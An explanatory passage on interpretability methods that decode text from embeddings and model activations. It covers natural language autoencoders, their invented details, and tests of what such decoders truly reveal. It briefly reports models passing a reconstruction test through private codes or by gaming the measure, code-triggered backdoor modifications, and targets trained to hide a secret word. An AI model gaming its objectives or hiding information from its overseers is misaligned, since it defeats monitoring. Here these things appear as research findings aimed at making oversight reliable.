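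For the re-embedding check, suppose the unshifted outputs have an average similarity of 0.88 to their embeddings. At α = 0.5, they would have a similarity of about 0.88 × 0.894 = 0.79 to the shifted vectors, if their errors are unrelated to v. The new outputs reach 0.83, so they have followed the shift. When the shift is along a random direction instead, the new outputs score 0.79, no better than unchanged text would.

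Finally, the researcher samples ten texts for the library report at α = 0.5. Seven describe divided opinion, two describe opposition and one describes support, so the decoder mostly produces text with a middle position rather than alternating between the extremes. All ten mention a library, but they name six different streets. The researcher can reasonably use v to study attitudes at distances up to about 0.5, but should ignore the street names at any distance.

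## What decoded text cannot establish, even when the controls are passed

Passing every control shows that a decoder's predictions depend on the embedding. Researchers usually want to conclude more from the decoded text: that a particular sentence reflects the vector, that a detail missing from the text is also missing from the vector, that a search engine uses what the decoder found, or that the encoder has learned something about the world. Each of these conclusions needs further evidence.

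### Does the embedding contain this particular statement?

A decoder can pass the controls by reading only a text's subject from the embedding and inventing the details, because the losses are averaged over all tokens. Testing a single claim requires comparing the probability the decoder gives the true detail with the probability it gives a plausible substitute, first using the text's own embedding and then using one from another text.

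Take the invented report "The council postponed its vote on the bridge repairs until March." For a detail d, a substitute d′ and the words c that precede them, the decoder's preference for the true detail is

A(e) = log q(d | e, c) − log q(d′ | e, c)

and the part of this preference that comes from the right embedding is

T = A(e) − A(e′)

where e′ is the embedding of a different report. The language model's own preference for one word over the other appears in both terms and largely cancels. These are invented results for two details:

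| Detail / substitute | Probabilities, right embedding | Probabilities, other embedding | A(e) | A(e′) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge / library | 0.40 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 3.69 | −0.18 | 3.87 |
| March / September | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The decoder gets both the bridge and the month right, but only the bridge comes from the embedding. The right embedding raises the probability of March and September by the same factor, perhaps because it conveys that the council set a date. The language model gives March twice the probability of September with any embedding.

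The substitute word should fit the sentence equally well, and several substitutes are better than one. As in a hard shuffle, the other embeddings should come from reports on similar subjects. If a detail spans several tokens, its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

A positive T shows that the right embedding makes the correct word more likely, but the decoder may still write a different word. Suppose the correct word is "March". If the decoder gives "March" a probability of 0.3 and "May" 0.4 with the right embedding, and 0.1 and 0.4 with another embedding, then T is 1.1, but the decoder still writes "May". Both T and A(e) need to be positive.

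The language model may also infer the detail from something else the embedding conveys. For example, if the report mentions snow, the embedding may convey winter, which would lead the model to favour March over September. To reduce this problem, the researcher can change "March" to "September" in the report, embed both versions and compare A for the two embeddings. Both versions mention snow, so any difference in A must come from the edit.

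*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison for written descriptions of a language model's internal vectors. A second language model answers a question from the right description, from the description of a closely related text with a different answer, or from no description. One pair of texts is "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. A description that mentions only a loan between Alice and Bob doesn't help the second model answer. The paper reports separately how much the right description helps and how much the wrong one misleads.

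The best reason to take a decoded sentence literally is the decoder's measured accuracy. Researchers can test it on hundreds of texts for each kind of detail, such as months, surnames, amounts and negations, and count how often it gets that detail right. If it gets 95 percent of surnames right on new texts, a surname decoded from another embedding deserves about that much trust. But the measured accuracy applies only to texts like those in the test, so it gives little support to a surname decoded from the average of a cluster of embeddings.

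### Checking the text by mapping it back

The re-embedding check converts decoded text back into a vector after decoding, but the result can also be used to train the decoder. Recent work of this kind has mostly studied the internal vectors of language models, which represent a model's state at one token rather than a whole text. The risk that the decoder will invent content is much the same with these vectors.

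#### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a system that Anthropic had used to audit its models. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an internal vector h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and turns it back into a vector R(z). Training reduces the average squared error

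E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor is trained by regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To keep them in ordinary English, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial behaviour.

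The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a system that always returns the average vector and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user before the prompt gave any plausible clue of one. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

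The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the Joseon dynasty but named a source the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

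Lek and colleagues found even more invented content in descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the assertions. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. Some unsupported assertions may be reasonable guesses about what comes next rather than errors. Others are clearly errors, such as the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in the description of a text that gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

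They also trained autoencoders for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became better at distinguishing closely related texts, rising from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4. But an index of unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, and its correlation with reconstruction quality was between 0.78 and 0.96. This differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw in Claude. The two studies used different models and methods of judging claims, and neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

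#### Why a false sentence can improve reconstruction

For example, suppose a vector has two coordinates, one for Korean history and one that distinguishes between kings, and the true vector is (1, 0.2).

| Description | Reconstructed vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "A historical text" | (0.5, 0) | 0.29 |
| Names the wrong Korean king | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.10 |
| Names the right Korean king | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 |

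Training rewards the verbalizer most for naming the right king, but it rewards a wrong name much more than a vague description, because the wrong name still conveys the right country and period. So training encourages the verbalizer to guess when it can't tell which king the text mentions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. The error rose most when they deleted true claims, less for false claims related to the text, and least for unrelated false claims. The pattern was noisy, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

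Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this order is to be expected if the score rewards closeness to the right vector rather than truth. Their main objection is to claims about what a vector does. They imagine a vector described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the vector, in which case the second could be false without affecting the score.

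They accept that changing such words sometimes changes the reconstruction, as it did when the researchers replaced "rewarded" with "penalised" in a description. But they think this shows that the word points to a particular state, not that it describes the state's role correctly. The deletion experiment covered only claims about the input text, so it doesn't answer this objection.

Other evidence also suggests that text can identify a vector without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this to show that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited the reconstruction test and found that models could pass it by conveying the gist or by using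 private codes. Training against the test led to collapse or to gaming the measure. Training the model under study to make chosen content easier to decode did work in the paper's experiments, but it changes the model, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to interpret an existing encoder.

**Changing the objective.** Part of the problem is that the reconstructor returns a single vector. Suppose a vector could point up, down, left or right, and it is correctly described as horizontal. Left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best single prediction is no better than before. Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with one that models the range of vectors compatible with a description. It uses the description to remove noise from a copy of the vector, so ruling out up and down now earns a reward. The new system kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited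 the increase in invented claims, but 61 to 73 percent of its assertions still lacked support in the source.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a language model judge that rewarded claims it could verify in the source and penalised false ones. Fifty further rounds of training with this judge made the claims substantially more accurate, but when they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

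A text-embedding decoder like Brinner and Zarrieß's has an advantage here, since it trains on the source text itself and its loss penalises wrong details. It invents details for a different reason, which is that it has to write a month even when the embedding does not determine one. It then writes the most probable month, even if that probability is only 0.2. Printing the probability next to each name and number would warn the reader, but a high probability may still come from the language model rather than the embedding, so the single-claim test needs a second embedding.

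#### Writing examples instead of descriptions

A system published in November 2026 avoids making claims about the vector at all. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write example texts that produce an internal vector close to a given one. For a target v and a text x, the score is

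s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the vector that the model under study computes at token t. Anyone can check an example by running the model on it, without a judge or a trained reconstructor.

They started from a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, trained it first on pairs of vectors and texts, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the score. These are the average similarities for new vectors, after subtracting the average vector from both sides:

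| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Best passage from a corpus of 10 million tokens | 0.60 |
| Text from a natural language autoencoder | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| One generated example | 0.80 |
| Best of 64 generated examples | 0.87 |

The autoencoder was not trained to produce texts with this property, so the comparison favours the new system. The two systems scored closer together on a test of usefulness. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made vectors for 334 known concepts and asked a language model judge to choose the right concept from ten, based on eight texts. The judge was right 95.8 percent of the time with the generated examples, 92.8 percent with the autoencoder's descriptions and 61.4 percent with corpus passages. When given examples written for a different concept, the judge never chose the target.

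The same idea works well for text embeddings, because anyone with access to the encoder can embed an example and measure its similarity to the target. A high similarity shows only that the encoder places the example near the target vector. It doesn't show that the example means the same thing as the source text, as the search on noisy gte-base embeddings demonstrated.

Generated examples can also mislead by being too similar. When a language model described features of Qwen from the generated examples, its descriptions covered only 38 percent of the new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on corpus passages. The objective rewards closeness but not variety. Suppose a cluster contains complaints about late deliveries of parcels, groceries and furniture. Eight examples about parcels might all lie close to the cluster's average, and a reader would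 conclude that the cluster was only about parcels. Comparing the examples with real texts from different parts of the cluster would reveal the missing topics.

### Is a missing detail missing from the embedding?

An encoder may preserve negations even if the decoder never reproduces them. The decoder may be too weak to recover them, as the gap between low-rank and full fine-tuning showed for images, or the texts may be unlike those it trained on.

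Bazzani and Mossing list three possible reasons why a description may omit something. The information may be absent from the vector. It may be present, but the training objective may not reward reporting it. Or the objective may reward it, but the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. They found results consistent with each explanation in their autoencoders for Qwen3-8B:

- The descriptions stopped getting better at revealing a blog author's age after the first 100 rounds of training, whatever the researchers changed. Claude Opus 4.8 also found age harder to infer from the text than a book's period or a writer's native language, so Qwen's vectors may contain little information about it.
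- The descriptions got better at revealing when a book was written, then got worse while reconstruction was still improving. The information was evidently available, but other content may have been more useful for reconstruction.
- The ability to reveal a secret word kept improving for most of the training, which suggests that the verbalizer was still learning.

The training objective of a text-embedding decoder can also give little weight to important details. Suppose that using the embedding correctly would raise the probability of "not" from 0.1 to 0.9 wherever it occurs. This lowers the loss by 2.2 nats, or 0.11 nats per token in a text of 20 tokens. If one text in twenty contains such a negation, the average reduction over the corpus is less than 0.006 nats per token. Using the topic might reduce the loss a hundred times as much. A mapping that ignores negation therefore has only a slightly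 higher loss, though the omission could reverse the meaning of a text.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues modified a language model so that a three-digit code triggered it to produce certain words. Each modification used a single direction to detect its code, so the correct description of that direction was known. The modifications worked on 95.3 percent of new prompts containing the code but only 0.1 percent of those with unrelated codes. When the researchers gave these directions to their example writer, none of its texts named the code. For modifications triggered by ordinary words such as "Norway" or "violin", 69 percent of the texts named the trigger. The directions responded reliably to the codes, so the texts' failure to name a code was not evidence that the direction was unrelated to it.

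They also tested 512 features, directions that a separate network had learned from the model's internal vectors. For 6.5 percent of them, none of 64 generated texts activated the feature. These failures were common for features related to lists and tables but very rare for features related to topics. Texts that activated the features did exist, since another language model could write some after seeing passages from a corpus. If text-embedding decoders have similar weaknesses, they may reveal what a document is about better than how it is organised.

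A researcher can look for a missing detail directly by training a probe to predict only that detail from the embedding. For negation, the researcher could embed pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain "not", train the probe on some pairs and test it on others with different subjects. If the probe succeeds, the decoder has missed something in the embedding. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that linear probes classified Chalnev's vectors better than the descriptions did.

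The conclusion that an embedding lacks a detail is best defended as a claim about usable information, meaning what a given decoder or probe can recover. If a well-trained decoder, a stronger one and a dedicated probe all fail to recover the detail from embeddings of familiar texts, while the same methods succeed with another encoder, then the first encoder at least makes the detail much harder to recover. That may be all that matters to someone choosing an encoder, but it doesn't prove that the detail is gone.

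### Does a search engine use what the decoder recovers?

A decoder may recover a detail that has no effect on search results. Suppose an encoder represents a report's date along a direction u of length 1. A search engine scores the document by the product e · q, where q is the embedding of the query. Removing the date direction from the document gives

e′ = e − (e · u)u

and changes the score by exactly

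e · q − e′ · q = (e · u)(q · u)

The effect depends on the query as well as the document. If e · u is 0.05 for new reports and −0.05 for old ones, with little variation within each group, a probe can identify the date almost perfectly. But if q · u is only 0.02 for a typical query, removing the direction changes the score by 0.001. When neighbouring results differ by 0.01, their order will hardly ever change. (If the search engine rescales e′ to length 1, the score changes slightly more or less.)

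Decoding information from an embedding doesn't show that a search engine uses it. The best argument that it does is that the engine receives only the vector and computes a score that is linear in it. If a linear map can extract a document's date, some query vector could also rank documents by date. But real queries may never have a large component in that direction. The same limit applies to a linear classifier with weights w. If u is the unit vector along the date direction, that component of the embedding e adds (e · u)(w · u) to the score, which is small when w · u is small.

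To find out whether a system uses a detail, researchers have to intervene by changing the detail and observing the system's output. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as their standard. The model completed a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed an internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The replacement should not have had this effect if the feature had not contributed to the answer.

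Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used decoded text to intervene on Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a couplet. The description decoded at the end of the first line indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor. Adding the difference between these vectors to the model's internal vector changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The intervention provided evidence that the plan affected the output, which no reconstruction score could have done.

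For a search engine, the most natural intervention is to edit the document. The researcher changes the date in each report, embeds the new version and runs a set of real queries. If the rankings change no more than they do after an unimportant edit of similar size, the date has little influence on these searches. The researcher can also test a direction that represents the date by editing the vector along it and comparing the effect with that of edits along random directions. A negative result is harder to interpret here, because the embedding may also represent the date along other directions.

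#### Predicting the vector from known features

One method, intermediate between decoding and intervention, estimates how much each feature contributes to a vector. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is needed, using the speech model wav2vec2. At the best layer for each task, probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. These figures do not show that the speaker contributes more to the model's vectors, because the tasks have different numbers of classes and a small part of a vector may be enough to identify the speaker.

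Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction. Instead of predicting a feature from the vector, it predicts the vector from known features:

1. Describe each input by a list of features, such as its words, grammar, speaker and speech sounds.
2. Train a linear regression, with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict the model's vectors from all these features.
3. Measure the share of variance in new vectors that the regression leaves unexplained.
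4. Remove one group of features, retrain the regression and measure how much this share rises.

The increase in error shows how much the removed group contributes beyond the others, on a scale that allows direct comparison. It also helps separate the contributions of correlated features. A decoder may seem to recover grammar when it only recovers words, since many words nearly always have the same grammatical role. If removing the grammatical features raised the error even when the words remained, grammar would contribute something of its own. Shen and colleagues found that grammar and vocabulary did contribute independently. The speaker's influence varied strongly with the model's training and the dataset.

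For text embeddings, the features could include topic, length, sentiment, place names and the presence of a negation. The result would also be relevant to search. For unit-length embeddings, the squared distance between two texts is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and its average over random pairs is twice the total variance. A feature that independently explains 1 percent of the variance therefore accounts for 1 percent of the average squared distance, but it could still determine which of two nearly identical documents ranks higher.

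An encoding probe can measure only the features the researcher thought to include, and a linear probe may miss complicated effects. Shen and colleagues also stress that the method is observational, so it can't show what role a feature plays in a model's computation. It is useful alongside a decoder for checking what the decoded texts suggest. If they always preserve the sentiment of a review, the encoding probe can estimate how much of the embedding is explained by sentiment, and editing the reviews can show whether sentiment affects the search results.

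### Does the text reveal what the encoder knows?

Suppose the source text is "She won the Nobel Prize for discovering radium", and the decoder returns a sentence about Marie Curie. The decoded sentence would be the same whether the encoder placed the text close to others about Curie or preserved only the prize and the radium, with the decoder's language model adding the name.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (ICML 2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examine this problem for language models. They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal vectors but not from the model's input and ordinary output. They tested two methods in which a language model answers questions about the internal vectors of another model, the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the answering model for this task and gives it the vectors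 of all the input's tokens. Patchscopes needs no training and gives the answering model the vector of a single token.

#### A baseline that sees only the input

The questions came from six collections used in earlier work. They asked, for example, for a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. The baseline was the same kind of language model, but it received the input text and the question, with no vectors. These are the average accuracies:

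| Language model | Input text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method did better on average than a model that had only read the input. Good results on these questions are therefore no evidence that the methods reveal the target's knowledge, because the answering model could recognise the country from the vectors and recall the currency itself.

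To test this, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's internal vectors. A language model then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. When the reconstruction used the vectors of all tokens, the answers about currencies were right 79 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model that answered, compared with 79 percent for LIT. Accuracy was lower than LIT's on some other questions, particularly those about athletes' sports, where it was 39 to 76 percent compared with LIT's 84. The vectors thus contained enough of the input to explain much of the methods' success.

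#### People whom only the target model knew

The researchers then created PersonaQA, a collection of biographies of invented people. They trained target models on these biographies so that the targets contained facts that the answering models lacked. In one version, the people's attributes matched stereotypes about their names. In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the attributes at random. In the fantasy version, both the people and the attributes were made up. The table shows accuracy on country of origin.

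| Version | Input text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes match names | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT seemed to work when a name was a good clue to the country, but its accuracy fell sharply when the name gave no clue. In the fantasy version, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, including favourite food and sport, although separate tests confirmed that the target had learned the facts. When the vectors came from the target trained on shuffled facts, the answers matched the original stereotypes more often than they matched what this target had learned.

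In a reverse test, the answering model had trained on the fantasy biographies and the target had not, so a faithful reading of the target's vectors should have scored zero. LIT scored between 12 and 45 percent. Some correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but they could not have come from the target's knowledge.

Despite these results, decoding can still reveal some of what a model knows. The fantasy version was an unusually hard test because the answering model had to produce made-up words it had never seen, although LIT also did badly on the shuffled version, which used ordinary words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a million questions and answers of several kinds about internal vectors. These models could recover biographical facts that a target had learned in fine-tuning and that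 did not appear in the input. When a target had been trained to hide a secret word, they found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used internal vectors. Broader training seems to help, but most attempts at this task still failed.

#### When the input is what one wants to know

People who study text embeddings often want to know what an embedding retains of its input. For example, they may want to know whether a diagnosis can be recovered from the stored embedding of a medical note, or whether the embeddings of two contracts that a search engine confuses preserve the clause that distinguishes them. A decoder that conveys nothing beyond the input still answers such questions, provided it receives only the embedding. The PersonaQA paper acknowledges that tests like its own can show whether a model has removed information about its input.

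A language model given the full text will usually do better than the decoder. Its score sets an upper limit for the decoder, and the difference between their scores shows how much the embedding and the decoder together lose. This baseline raises a serious objection only when the claim is about something the source text doesn't state.

In the Curie example, the researcher could give the language model the source sentence and ask who it describes. If the answer is Curie, the decoded name is no evidence that the encoder linked the sentence to her. A better test would use a connection that the language model could not have learned. The researcher could train a copy of the encoder on invented texts in which a town called Velmora is a fishing port, then train a new mapping for this copy on texts that never mention Velmora. If the copy's embedding of "She moved to Velmora last year" decodes to sentences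 about boats and harbours, and the original encoder's embedding, decoded with its own mapping, does not, the association must have come from the copy's training.
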